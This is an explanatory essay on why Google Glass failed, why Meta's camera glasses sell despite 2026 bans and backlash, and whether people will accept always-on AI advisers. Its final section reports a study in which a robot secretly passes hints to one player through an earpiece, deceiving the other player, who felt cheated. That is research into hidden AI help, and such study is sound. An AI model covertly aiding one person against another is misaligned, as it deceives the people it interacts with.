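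Caller ID divided risks and benefits fairly evenly, because nearly everyone with a telephone both made and received calls. With Glass, the risks and benefits mostly fell to different people. If one of 30 customers in a café wore it, that person had the maps and messages while the other 29 wondered whether they were being filmed. Few of the 29 were likely to become wearers themselves, because Glass cost $1,500. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of more recent camera glasses, found a similar division between wearers, who considered recording reasonable in all six settings studied, and bystanders, who objected much more in some settings than in others.

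Hong had seen this kind of reaction before. In the early 1990s, researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory developed badges that tracked where people were in a building. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Orwellian Dream Come True". The researchers had built in no privacy protections, and they usually told journalists how the badges worked rather than what anyone would gain from them. Hong thought Google was repeating the privacy mistake with Glass, though it was doing somewhat better at explaining the benefits.

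Hong's argument explains why people were hostile to Glass better than it explains why Glass failed. People photographed by strangers on the beach in 1890 got nothing out of it, but Kodak cameras spread anyway. Bystanders' resentment can stop a product only if it affects the buyer or the maker. Bystanders can embarrass wearers, persuade venues to keep them out or press politicians for a law, and all three happened to Glass to some extent. Hong did not think Glass was certain to fail, because people's expectations change if they come to see real value in a technology. Facebook users were furious in 2006 when the News Feed began showing friends' updates in one place, but much of the criticism died out within months.

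The sociologist Whitney Boesel argues in *Google Glass Doesn’t Have a Privacy Problem. You Do* (2014) that Glass was a case of "foregrounding", in which a new technology makes an existing problem more visible and people mistake the technology for the cause. Men were taking sexual photographs of women without their consent before Glass, and would continue if every pair disappeared. Google, Facebook and the National Security Agency were already collecting information about nearly everyone, much of it from other people's use of their products, but this was easier to ignore than a camera on a stranger's face.

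Some of the Seattle customers reasoned similarly when they compared the glasses with phones and security cameras. But those who thought the glasses were different also had a point. People recognize the gesture of raising a phone to take a picture, which Glass wearers did not need to make. Boesel accepted that Glass might make secret photographs easier, so even by her account it could have made an old problem worse. The blame could have hurt Glass whether or not it was deserved.

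In *Ethics from Within* (2018), Kudina and Verbeek studied how the argument about Glass changed the way people talked about privacy. The article starts from a dilemma named after the technology scholar David Collingridge: a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but difficult to change by the time people know them. Kudina and Verbeek add that the technology may also alter the values people use to judge it. Someone trying to predict in 2012 whether Glass would violate privacy would have had to predict what people would mean by privacy once they had encountered Glass.

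Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions about Glass, in which people were working out new meanings of privacy as they argued. They propose this method as a middle course between writing speculative scenarios about a technology's future and regulating it as a social experiment without trying to anticipate its effects. The method can reveal which objections are taking shape. But people who comment online about a new gadget are not a representative sample, and the study cannot show how many potential buyers changed their minds. It does suggest that polls from 2013 recorded opinions people were still forming.

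### Would Glass have sold if nobody had minded?

Social disapproval caused the failure if the same $1,500 device, with the same features and under the same laws, would have succeeded had nobody thought less of its wearers. In several surveys that asked people why they did not want Glass, privacy was rarely the main reason.

In Pollfish's *Watch the GLASS* (2013), 28 per cent of respondents found Glass unattractive and worried about looking strange in it. Another 27 per cent gave the price as a reason not to buy it, 20.6 per cent thought it was useless, 18.6 per cent mentioned the privacy of personal data and 5.4 per cent mentioned the battery. The low figure for the battery is not very informative, since few respondents could have used Glass for a whole day. In a survey by Northwestern University's journalism school, described in the blog post *Survey* (2013), the most common objections were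 the potential for distraction and the cost.

Even fewer people opposed Glass out of concern for bystanders. SiliconIndia's *8 Real Reasons Why People Say 'No' To Google Glass* reports a survey in which only 16 per cent of people who were against Glass worried about infringing other people's privacy with the camera, while a quarter worried about sharing their own information with Google and other companies. A social norm could still have discouraged people from wearing Glass, since someone with no objection to filming strangers may not want to be called a Glasshole.

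The most useful survey on this question, by the app developer BiTE Interactive, separated price from other objections. HuffPost reported that, even if they could afford Glass, 38 per cent of people would not buy or wear it, and 10 per cent of American smartphone users would buy it and use it regularly, so cost was not the only obstacle. Forty-five per cent thought Glass would be too socially awkward or irritating, and 44 per cent found none of its features appealing.

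How much awkwardness mattered depends on how many of the people who found Glass awkward also saw no use for it. If nearly all of them did, a more tolerant public would have made little difference. If none did, up to 45 per cent of the public found Glass awkward but liked at least one of its features, and some of them might have bought an affordable pair if it had been more respectable. The published figures are compatible with both possibilities. "Irritating" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the wearer's own experience of the display.

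Surveys about hypothetical purchases are a weak basis for predicting sales. Pollfish found that more than 70 per cent of respondents were interested in buying Glass, but four months earlier only 24 per cent had told YouGov that they would consider it. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much over one summer, so most of the difference probably comes from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded.

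Owners' behavior is better evidence, though there is less of it. In *My Awkward Week with Google Glass*, a *Washington Post* review, Tsukayama describes often pushing the glasses up onto her head or putting them in her bag so that they would not be the only subject of conversation. Other people's reactions clearly limited her use of the device, even if many of those people were curious rather than hostile. This matters particularly for Glass, which was supposed to be more convenient than a phone because its owner was already wearing it. But she also said that she would not buy it at $1,500 and that it had a lot of evolving to do.

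Astro Teller, the head of Google's research laboratory, later attributed the failure of Glass to how Google had presented it. He said that the company had wanted to learn about social issues around Glass, but "ended up sending signals that it was a finished product". Google had put Glass on fashion runways while it was still a prototype. On this view, people judged the prototype as a finished product and found that it was expensive and had few uses. This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete, and Google would naturally prefer it to the explanation that the public disapproved of people who wore Glass.

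These causes also made one another worse. The high price meant that few people wore Glass, which made each wearer more conspicuous and left bystanders with little experience of the device. Glass also had few uses, so wearers had little reason to put up with the embarrassment. Cyclists in the 1890s endured laughter at their air tyres because the tyres helped them win races, but Glass offered most people no comparable advantage.

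Glass would therefore probably have struggled even if nobody had minded it, because few people would have paid that price for a device with so few uses. Disapproval made it less pleasant to own and may have led Google to give up sooner, but the evidence does not show that a friendlier public would have saved it. A cheaper and more useful version would have been a better test of how much disapproval mattered, but consumers could not buy one in 2014.

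### Glass at work

Some people found Glass useful even while others were making fun of it. In August 2013 a surgeon at Ohio State University wore it to consult a colleague during an operation, and said he had often forgotten it was there. When Google ended consumer sales, it claimed that use in workplaces was growing (Parkerson, 2015, *The Future of Google Glass Now That Explorer Program Is Gone*). Companies including Boeing and General Electric tested a new Enterprise Edition in their factories, and Google made it available to other businesses in July 2017. Google released a second version in 2019.

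The workplace edition shows that neither the basic design of Glass nor its camera made it unacceptable everywhere. People would wear it when they had a good reason to, such as a technician who needs to read instructions while using both hands for a repair.

Glass's success at work can't be attributed simply to a lack of disapproval, because too many other things changed at the same time. The employer paid for the glasses and chose a task that suited them. The new edition also had a better camera and a larger battery. Bystanders were mostly colleagues, who knew what the glasses were for and could complain to a manager. They may still have disliked the camera, but they had less reason to think badly of an employee for wearing glasses her boss had told her to wear.

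Google stopped selling the workplace edition too, in March 2023, and hostility from strangers in bars is not a plausible reason.

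## Why did camera glasses sell a decade later, and who objects now?

Meta released its first camera glasses in 2021, while Google was still selling Glass to factories. It develops them with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian group that makes Ray-Bans. Wearers can take photos, record video, listen to music, make phone calls and ask an AI assistant questions. The glasses have sold well to consumers, which Glass never did. They have also attracted more serious opposition, most of it several years after they went on sale.

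### A camera in ordinary sunglasses

Glass looked like nothing else people wore, so it drew attention to its wearers. Meta's glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans unless someone examines the frame, so buyers have much less reason to worry about looking strange. Meta also started with a brand whose frames people already liked enough to pay for, whereas Google tried to make a gadget fashionable by putting Glass on runways.

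One new model of Meta's glasses costs $300 (Road to VR, *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*), a fifth of what Google charged its Explorers. Meta's glasses are also much easier to buy. Explorers had to collect theirs in one of three American cities, but an optometrist in Romiley, near Manchester, sells Ray-Ban Metas (SmarterArticles, *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm*, 2026).

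The newer glasses also have clearer uses than Glass did. They work as headphones and as sunglasses or prescription glasses even when the camera is not in use, so an owner who feels awkward about filming around other people still has a reason to wear them. A Glass wearer who felt the same way had little use for the device beyond its tiny screen.

People have also had another ten years to get used to phone cameras, but this explains less than it seems to. Camera phones were already common when Glass appeared, and participants in Koelle's 2015 study still judged smart glasses more harshly than phones. Over the same ten years, the online audience for videos of strangers grew much larger, so appearing in one can now have greater consequences.

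All these things changed together, so the sales cannot show how much each contributed. Unlike a lower price or better uses, an ordinary appearance protects the wearer from disapproval even if other people still disapprove of camera glasses.

That protection leaves bystanders worse off. Customers in the Seattle cafés could at least see who was wearing the odd-looking device, but a bystander may not know that Meta's glasses have brought a camera into the room. *Meta glasses face more challenges* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in August that a market had emerged for apps that alert people to camera-equipped devices nearby.

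This also makes a social norm harder to enforce, since people cannot stare at a wearer they have not noticed. Objectors therefore have more reason to ask a venue or a legislator to act for them.

### How well they sell

EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables rose 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the latest period reported, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). The group's total revenue was €7.49 billion, up 7.2 per cent (EssilorLuxottica, 2026), so wearables grew nearly three times as fast as the business as a whole. Both growth rates exclude the effect of currency movements.

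The 20 per cent rise in revenue is only a rough guide to the popularity of camera glasses. The category also includes Nuance Audio, a range of glasses for people with hearing loss. Revenue can also grow at a different rate from the number of pairs sold. If the average price fell by 10 per cent, for example because many buyers chose the $300 model, a 20 per cent rise in revenue would mean a third more pairs sold. Neither figure measures how often people wear them.

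trend.at's *EssilorLuxottica* (2026) reports that smart-glasses sales weakened after a strong start to 2026, but demand for ordinary spectacles made up for it. The company's market value had almost halved in twelve months from a record €149 billion. Analysts attributed the fall to investors' concerns about its management and its young smart-glasses business.

### The objections of 2026

The most prominent complaint in 2026 was that men were using the glasses to film women secretly. By August, British news outlets were calling them "pervert glasses". Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat MP, said in a House of Commons debate that women were waking up after nights out to find videos of them had gone viral. She also objected that advertisements had promoted the glasses as a way "to film discreetly" (Black, 2026, *Mixed messages on smart glasses*).

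Researchers at the University of Sydney analysed 350 public Instagram videos from around the world. Thairath Online reports that men secretly recorded women in public places in about 60 per cent of the videos, and that 43 per cent targeted women with derogatory comments. The sample includes only published videos, so it cannot show what share of wearers film covertly. But the videos document actual harm, whereas much of the hostility to Glass was about what its wearers might do.

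New York's court system banned recording eyewear in all 1,240 of its courts from 20 July, the first US state court system to do so (Constantin, 2026, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*). Everyone, including lawyers and court staff, must hand over to court officers any glasses or headwear that can record sound or video. The ban includes prescription frames with a camera, so short-sighted wearers will need to bring another pair.

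By August, cinemas, American schools and the US immigration agency ICE were also restricting Meta's glasses. Constantin (2026), in *Meta smart glasses*, points out that their reasons were unrelated and that the cinema rule dates from 2014, the time of Google Glass. That rule is meant to stop people copying films, so counting bans overstates how far social disapproval has spread.

Around the start of October, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have penalized people for using smart glasses to record others without permission in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices, according to ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026).

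By contrast, Norway's government announced on 5 October that it would propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places. The Express Tribune's *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* (2026) lists parks, beaches, shopping centres, schools, swimming pools and gyms with changing rooms among the possible locations. People could still use the glasses privately, and an expert group would advise on permanent rules. A few days earlier, the Dutch eyewear chain Hans Anders had stopped selling Meta's glasses because of privacy concerns.

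Some of Meta's customers also objected. The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026) reported that more than 70 people who had bought the glasses and appeared in recordings were suing Meta over intimate and sensitive images of themselves. A social norm about wearing the glasses politely would not resolve their complaint, which is against the company.

Regulators elsewhere focused on making recording more obvious. By 20 October the European Data Protection Board, a body of the European Union's privacy regulators, had recommended clearer recording indicators. Australian officials discussed requiring lights that users cannot disable, but the government said the talks did not include an import ban.

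In Britain, the safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, told MPs on 4 November that the government was looking at restricting the glasses "in certain settings" and limiting sales "to certain users", but the government gave no timetable. The education ministry also announced plans that month to update its guidance to ban the glasses in schools, according to RTL Today's *UK parliament bans smart glasses on its grounds* (2026).

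The Liberal Democrats proposed a much stricter plan on 30 November that would let only people with impaired sight buy camera glasses. The week before, Dutch consumer and digital rights groups had asked a court to halt all sales.

On 2 December the British Parliament banned wearable cameras from its buildings and grounds, starting 7 December. The Express Tribune's *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament* (2026) reports that the ban also covers badges and earphones with cameras, but not phones or current smartwatches. Parliament evidently objects more to cameras that other people may not notice than to cameras in general. It presented the ban as a security measure, so privacy may not have been its only reason.

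### How much a recording light can do

Meta's main safeguard against covert filming is a white light on the front of the frame. The light blinks briefly for a photograph and continuously during a video, and it has no off switch, according to PPC Land (2026). The wearer has to press a button or give a spoken command to start recording, and the camera will not start if the light is covered.

Some users found ways around this, such as drilling the light out of the frame, which worked because the glasses could detect tape over the light but not damage to it. Meta's terms of service already forbade tampering, but some businesses offered to do it for users. In July Meta issued a compulsory update that disables the camera if the light is damaged or missing.

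Users could also start recording and then cover the light with a finger or tape. Meta fixed this on 27 August with an update that stops the camera when someone covers the light, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED*. Meta says several of the tampering businesses have since shut down, Android Central's *Meta just closed another loophole that could let its smart glasses record* reports.

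These changes make covert filming more difficult, but a bystander still has to see the light and know what it means. In Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording*, a tester found the light bright enough to notice in daylight, but harder to spot without looking directly at the glasses. It would not warn a woman walking ahead of the wearer, or a blind person. The Liberal Democrats want a compulsory shutter sound as well, which could alert both. Meta argues that a sound loud enough for people nearby to hear would not be practical, according to Fortune (2026).

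The light is also least reliable for the wearers who worry bystanders most. Suppose 100 people are wearing the glasses in a town centre one evening and ten of them are filming. If every light works, nobody with a dark light is filming. If four of the ten have disabled their lights, 94 people have dark lights and four of those are filming. The chance that any one of the 94 is filming is only about 4 per cent, but people who film openly have little reason to disable the light, so the four probably include the wearers with the worst intentions.

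Even bystanders who notice the recording light can only object or move away, whereas callers who disliked caller ID could hide their number by dialing *67. Google told its Explorers to ask permission before recording. Meta instead advises wearers to stop recording if anyone would rather they didn't, which leaves it to bystanders to speak up, and they cannot do that if they have not noticed the camera.

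European regulators have the more basic objection that there is no lawful basis for filming bystanders. If they are right, even a light that nobody could cover or disable would not make the filming legal.

### Faces, names and a camera that never stops

A video of a stranger becomes more dangerous when someone can attach a name to her face. In June, Meta removed face-recognition code from the app for its glasses after a public outcry. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), who write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated the removal as a victory in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*. But Finn Lutzow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council told CTV News in August that Meta had the technology "ready to go" and that it was only a matter of time before the glasses had it.

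The removal shows that protest can change what Meta puts in its app, but Meta may not have given up on the feature. People can also identify strangers without it, as they did with some of the women in the Sydney study. Face recognition could greatly help a blind person who wants to know who has just sat down at the table, and a ban would prevent that use too.

Meta has also tested an always-on mode called "super-sensing". According to Constantin, glasses in this mode would keep the recording light off. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* for May announced early access to a less ambitious feature, Auto-capture, which lets people "Live in the moment, while capturing it hands-free".

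A recording light seems unlikely to work on glasses whose camera is always on. Bystanders would have no warning if the light stayed off. If it stayed on all day, they could not tell whether a wearer was filming them or getting help finding the station, and they would probably learn to ignore it.

### Who would lose the glasses?

The best argument for camera glasses is that they help disabled people. Kaur told MPs that the glasses had been a "gamechanger" for people with visual impairments because they helped them navigate the world. Aled Brassington, the optometrist in Romiley, wrote to the *Guardian* in August that most people who bought Ray-Ban Metas from him had a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One customer can barely read, and the glasses now read him letters, labels and the small print on packets of tablets.

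People with poor sight are more likely than others to shop at an optometrist's, so Brassington's customers are not typical of Meta's. But they show how much the glasses can be worth to someone. SmarterArticles mentions earlier devices for disabled people that cost £4,000 and did less.

The glasses also help people with other disabilities. Aestumanda (2026), a disabled writer who cannot pick up a phone or point its camera, used them to make a call that would have been impossible without a feature that had arrived the day before. Aestumanda accepts that the backlash stems from real harm but fears losing the glasses to a ban or growing stigma.

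The Liberal Democrats' plan would protect only some of these users. Under the plan, set out in *Stop the SpecsOffenders*, a buyer would need a Certificate of Vision Impairment or evidence of an assessment by a low-vision professional in the National Health Service. Self (2026), in *Lib Dems*, adds that selling the glasses or passing them on to anyone else would be an offence. Neither Brassington's customer, who has trouble reading, nor Aestumanda, who cannot hold a phone, would qualify without also having poor sight.

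The plan might reduce suspicion of people who did qualify. Some people now see the glasses as a reading aid and others see a hidden camera, a disagreement that scholars of the social construction of technology would call interpretive flexibility. If only people with poor sight could buy the glasses, strangers would have good reason to assume that a wearer needed them. But this would take time, because the law would not remove the glasses that other people already own.

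Other restrictions include exceptions for disabled people. The British Parliament may grant them on medical or accessibility grounds, and Norway is considering them for vulnerable groups. An exception allows a blind visitor to wear camera glasses inside, but the other people in the room may not know why she is wearing them.

### When sales and bans grow together

The disapproval has affected wearers. Brassington wrote that the coverage had given his patients, who had bought the glasses to help them manage the journey into town, a new worry that strangers would assume the worst of them. In July, Bell (2026) reported in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that online criticism was affecting whether and how people wore the glasses. It is not clear how common this is. Sales figures would not show it, because they include glasses that people bought but don't wear.

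Disapproval may also have contributed to the slowdown in sales. The timing fits, since sales weakened after a strong start to the year and the criticism grew sharply over the summer. But rapid growth is hard to sustain from a higher base, and many of the keenest buyers may already have had a pair.

A better test would be to compare sales of the same glasses in countries with strong and weak opposition. EssilorLuxottica's published figures are not detailed enough for this. Its direct sales to consumers grew by more than 10 per cent in the region that includes Britain, the Netherlands and Norway, but that figure includes ordinary spectacles.

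Meta's glasses are still selling, which makes it harder to argue that disapproval was enough to end Google Glass. The easiest explanation for the sales is that Meta's buyers get more for less money than the Explorers did, so they have more reason to put up with criticism. But the comparison is imperfect. Meta's wearers can often avoid disapproval because nobody notices the camera, so they may not be braver or better liked than the Explorers were.

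High sales have probably also helped to bring about the restrictions. As more people wear the glasses, each wearer stands out less, which makes it easier for the next person to buy a pair. But more wearers also make more recordings, which leaves more people with a grievance. In 2013 legislators had only the Explorers to worry about. Sabine now wants the government to act before Christmas, when she expects sales could "take off on a mass scale". Her fear of acting too late is one side of Collingridge's dilemma.

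Most of the bans so far limit where people can wear the glasses, much as a concert hall limits phone calls, so people can obey them without giving up their glasses. The Dutch lawsuit and the Liberal Democrats' plan are more dangerous to Meta because they would stop most people in those countries from buying a pair. People who disapprove of the glasses could then use the law to end most sales, even if many others still wanted them and were willing to wear them in public.

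## Will people accept AI advisers that listen all the time?

Most people who wear camera glasses record only now and then, but an always-on AI adviser has to pick up sound or images for much of the day, because nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter.

Products that people call "always listening" differ in what they do with the sound. A smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo waits for a wake word like "Alexa" before it responds. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) reports that Bee, a $49.99 pendant, records everything it hears unless its owner mutes it. Friend, another pendant, listens constantly and sometimes sends its owner an unprompted message, such as one wishing them luck before an interview.

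These behaviours don't have to go together. A pendant could record all day without ever speaking, or an earpiece could whisper advice without keeping a recording. They also give other people different reasons to object. A visitor who dislikes a smart speaker mainly has to trust that it isn't recording by mistake. With a pendant like Bee, the visitor's words end up in the owner's files. If a device whispers to its owner during the conversation, the visitor may also be talking to someone who is getting help.

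### From the microphone to the ear

Suppose Ana wears an always-on adviser to lunch with Ben, a colleague, who mentions that he may soon change jobs. In a wake-word device, a small program checks the last second or so of sound for the wake word and discards the sound if it finds no match. Sometimes it detects the word by mistake and starts recording. A continuous device skips this check and passes on all the speech it detects.

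Speech-recognition software, on Ana's phone or a company's server, then turns the speech into text and may label who said what. The adviser stores the text, or a summary of it, with the date. When Ana next meets Ben, the software searches this memory for related passages and gives them to a language model along with the latest part of the conversation. The model generates advice, such as that Ana should ask about the new job. If the adviser speaks unprompted, the software also has to determine whether the advice is worth an interruption, which it usually isn't.

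Ana gets the advice through a loudspeaker, on a screen or in her ear. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an in-ear assistant that whispers one to three words without being asked, which would be enough to remind her of Ben's plans.

| Step | What Ben can notice | What Ben can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The device, if it is in view, and perhaps a light | He can ask Ana to mute it or take it off, or stop talking |
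| Transcription | Nothing | Nothing, once the microphone has his words |
| Memory | Nothing, unless Ana later quotes him too exactly | He can ask her to delete the text, but cannot check that she has |
| Inference | Nothing | Nothing |
| Advice | A voice or a glance at a screen, but little or nothing if Ana wears an earpiece | He can object only if he notices |

Ben's only good chance to refuse comes at the start, but he can take it only if he knows what the device does, and he may well not be told. *Mind the Gap* reports that bystanders expected people wearing camera glasses to ask for consent beforehand significantly more than wearers were willing to ask.

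Designers have mostly concentrated on the owner's experience. *LLAMAPIE* warns, in its rubric for grading the assistant, that frequent whispers, even excellent ones, may disrupt the flow of a conversation. The rubric also requires the assistant to be transparent, which it defines as "understandable to the user". An adviser could meet that definition even if the other people in the conversation never learned that it existed.

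### The speaker in the kitchen

Smart speakers are the best evidence that people will live with an always-on microphone. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes research by Humphry and Chesher on what they call pre-domestication, the cultural work that prepares a technology for the home before anyone buys it. People already knew talking computers from films, and manufacturers built on this with carefully chosen names and voices. Manufacturers promised little more than a weather forecast from the speakers of about 2014 to 2018, and households gradually discovered other uses.

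Mascheroni's *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?* followed 20 families who had a smart speaker at home and at least one child aged eight or younger. How parents and children communicated with the speaker depended on whether they attributed human or machine-like traits to it, and on whether it responded as they expected.

Some households gave up their smart speakers. *'It's Not a Romantic Relationship'* (Voit, Niess and colleagues, 2020) collects stories of both adoption and abandonment. How people used the speaker changed social behaviour in some homes, but the paper also identifies barriers and unmet requirements, so some of the disappointment had nothing to do with what anyone thought of the owner.

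Owners who worry about privacy can keep the speaker but unplug it, mute it, or avoid it. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of Saudi homes, takes its title from these three responses. The researchers also asked owners whether they told guests about the speaker. Guests have less control over it than family members, who can argue about where it goes and unplug it at night.

*Externalized Domestication*, by Brause and Blank, extends domestication theory to the networks that smart speakers belong to. Sound from the kitchen may travel to a company's servers, where the household's rules do not apply. A pendant that records continuously also enters the homes of other people, who may have decided against having a smart speaker. The success of smart speakers therefore suggests that people may accept other stationary devices that wait for a wake word, but it is much weaker evidence that they will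 accept a dinner guest wearing a continuous recorder.

### Bad gadgets and disliked ones

Humane's AI Pin, a small computer with a camera that people clipped to their clothes, is the best-known failure among AI wearables. It went on sale in 2024 and cost $699 plus a monthly subscription. Reviewers complained that it was slow and often wrong, and Humane discontinued it in February 2025. The pin did not listen all the time, because its owner had to touch it first, and a light came on when it was recording. Its poor performance is also enough to explain its failure, so the pin provides little evidence about whether people would have accepted a good always-on adviser.

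The objections to Friend are more social. In 2025 New Yorkers wrote protests on its subway advertisements. The company relaunched the pendant in July 2026 with a speaker and newer AI models, but Campbell (2026), in *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*, complained of its "off-putting ideas about how humans should use AI". Better technology could not resolve that complaint, because Campbell disliked the device's purpose. The complaint also differs from a bystander's worry about being recorded, since someone might find it sad to befriend a pendant even if it had no microphone.

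Buyers also had financial reasons to hesitate. PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* (2026) reports that the relaunch sharply raised the price and added a subscription for memory. If Friend sells badly, it will be hard to tell whether people objected to a device that listens all the time or to the price.

Note-taking devices have done better. Plaud, which makes small recorders that transcribe and summarize conversations, had two million users by June 2026 and projected $500 million in sales for the year, according to *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026). That is $250 per user, so the projection depended on many new customers or much more spending by existing ones. Still, two million users is a respectable number for a category that many had written off after Humane failed.

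A note-taker has a respectable purpose that others at a meeting can understand and may share, since everyone can benefit from an accurate record. People also tend to switch one on for a particular meeting, so colleagues have a chance to object. Some automatic note-takers for video calls appear in the list of participants, where the host can remove them. Others capture sound on the user's own computer, where the other participants can't see them. We can't tell from user numbers how colleagues feel about either kind, or how many colleagues know a note-taker is being used.

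Recording can become common in meetings while few people use recorders. If a share p of employees wears one, and employees choose independently, the chance that a meeting of n people includes at least one recorder is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of employees wear recorders, the chance that at least one person in a meeting is wearing one is about 10 per cent for a meeting of two and 40 per cent for a meeting of ten. An employee who has never bought a recorder could therefore be recorded several times a week.

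### What the large companies are selling

Technology companies announced many new AI gadgets in the second half of 2026. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* mentions bag charms, smart speakers and digital work badges. Meta's Muse Charm, a pocket-sized device with a small touchscreen, was due to launch on 3 December for $299. The owner presses a button before speaking to it (Tsai, *Muse Charm*, 2026). Meta also markets it as a notetaker and promises "timely suggestions".

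Meta has also introduced glasses with microphones but no camera, starting at $349. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) points out that Meta began developing them well before the backlash, apparently to make the glasses lighter and cheaper rather than to satisfy people who object to cameras. Bystanders may still find them less alarming, though a microphone can pick up a conversation that a camera would miss.

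Apple has taken another approach with new summary tools for its watch. Techsponential explains that they use what the watch picks up as context for AI but do not leave a recording that people can view. If this works as intended, people need not fear that an embarrassing clip will circulate, but the owner can still use the summary.

The largest companies are still developing devices that come closer to a true always-on adviser. OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a screenless speaker that people can carry around the house. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, cites a Bloomberg report that the device is planned for 2027 and may use cameras, sensors and personal data to offer help proactively. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) gives an expected price of $300 to $400. Horsey (2026) reports in *What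 Meta’s Al Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy* that Meta is using technology from Limitless, a startup it acquired in 2025, to develop a pendant with always-on audio, which it plans to test in 2027.

OpenAI's speaker would have the advantage of staying at home, where people have accepted smart speakers. But it would add cameras and unprompted speech, which most of those households never agreed to. Meta's pendant would be a harder test of acceptance because its owner could wear it anywhere.

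### Too embarrassed to ask about the bus

Wearers may be reluctant to use an adviser even when nobody complains. In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) asked eight researchers, software engineers and students to wear Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for at least six hours a day for seven days. The participants logged their experiences and gave interviews at the end.

Participants avoided speaking to the assistant in libraries, classrooms and offices, even when they needed help. Six found the wake phrase "Hey Meta" cumbersome, and several tapped the glasses instead. Five said bystanders wrongly thought they were recording. The blinking light meant to reassure people attracted attention. One wearer said people "kept staring when the light blinked", then added, "or at least I felt that way".

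The wearer who made that last remark may have been wrong about the staring. Six participants said unwanted attention made them hesitate to use the assistant. If many wearers overestimate how much others object, pluralistic ignorance could keep them from using it in places where few people would mind. They are probably right, though, that people would object in a library.

The participants had other problems besides social discomfort. Six ran out of new things to ask, because their commute, the weather and the bus times were the same every day. Two said a phone would do the same job. These counts are approximate, since the researchers report that nine people avoided speaking aloud in a study of eight. The study lasted a week, which is too short to show whether wearers would have grown used to the attention.

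Kim and colleagues then built an assistant that lets people say less. Instead of asking when the next M11 bus arrives, a commuter can say "bus?", or say nothing and let the software infer the question from what she asked at the same stop on other days. In laboratory and outdoor tests, this reduced the effort of asking without much loss of accuracy. But the software can fill in the missing words only because it has stored where she was, what she was doing and what was around her. Bystanders might not think that making the wearer less embarrassed justifies storing more information.

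In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) tried the opposite solution, an adviser that people take off. The device is shaped like a pen, sits behind the ear, and has a microphone and camera. Six people wore it for 12 to 30 minutes while studying or working at a whiteboard, pressing it to take a photo and holding it down to ask a question. Removing it felt like a definite end to the session, but putting it on did not feel like a clear beginning. One participant thought the session started only when they pressed the device.

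Several participants liked using the device only at moments they chose. They were still uncomfortable using it around other people, who might overhear them or notice the camera. Yet they were interested in more proactive help, which would require the device to listen or watch when they had not asked it to. The sample is tiny and the researchers did not interview bystanders, so it is unclear whether people nearby would understand that a device in someone's pocket had stopped listening.

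Many designers have assumed that a gesture is a problem in itself if onlookers can see it but not its result. Researchers call such interactions "suspenseful". An example is tapping a pair of glasses and getting a private answer. Design guidelines advise against these interactions, mainly because of a 2010 experiment by Montero and colleagues with only 16 participants.

*How Problematic are Suspenseful Interactions?* (Uhde, 2025) repeated the test with 281 people in Britain. Each watched one of four short videos of a woman unlocking her car. She either pointed the key openly or pressed it inside her bag, and the headlights either flashed or stayed dark. Participants then rated how acceptable the gesture was and how they would feel making it in public.

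The open gesture with no visible result did worst on nearly every comparison, but the differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.2 or less, where zero means no difference. Its median rating was still the highest possible on all three main scales. About 17 per cent of participants misjudged what an onlooker could see in their video, but leaving them out did not change the main results.

People who tap their glasses therefore probably don't need to worry much about the tap. But unlocking a car is a very easy case, because everyone knows what a key is for and nobody loses anything if the lights don't flash. In a conversation, the hidden result might be advice about the other person. Uhde does not claim that the high ratings for unlocking a car apply to other situations.

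### "Severely cheated"

In *Just Between Us?*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) tested hidden help in a card game. Twenty pairs of people, mostly university staff and students, played against each other and an animated robot character on a screen. Each of the three players held a different card: rock, paper or scissors. Players took turns choosing which of the other two to challenge. Since each card beats exactly one of the others, a player with no information about the others' cards had an even chance of choosing correctly.

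Each pair played with and without a secret channel between one player and the robot. When the channel was open, that player wore an earpiece through which the robot revealed its card. If the robot had rock and the wearer had paper, the other player must have scissors, so the wearer should challenge the robot. The hint raised the chance of winning such a turn from 50% to 100%. On the robot's turn, the wearer could help the robot by tilting his or her head slightly to the right. The other player knew nothing about the channel until the game was over.

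The exchange worked as planned in 39 of 40 turns. In the remaining turn, the wearer withheld the signal and later said they were trying to make the robot lose. Wearers felt no more tense when they were getting secret help. Their average score for pressure and tension was 1.71 with the channel and 1.80 without it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Some of the other players noticed nothing, and one of them said they probably wouldn't have guessed the secret even if they had seen the earpiece. Another player did notice that the wearer "was suddenly winning more rounds". After the researchers explained the channel, one player said, "Afterwards, I feel severely cheated." A wearer conceded that it had been a little unfair but thought this was fine in a game.

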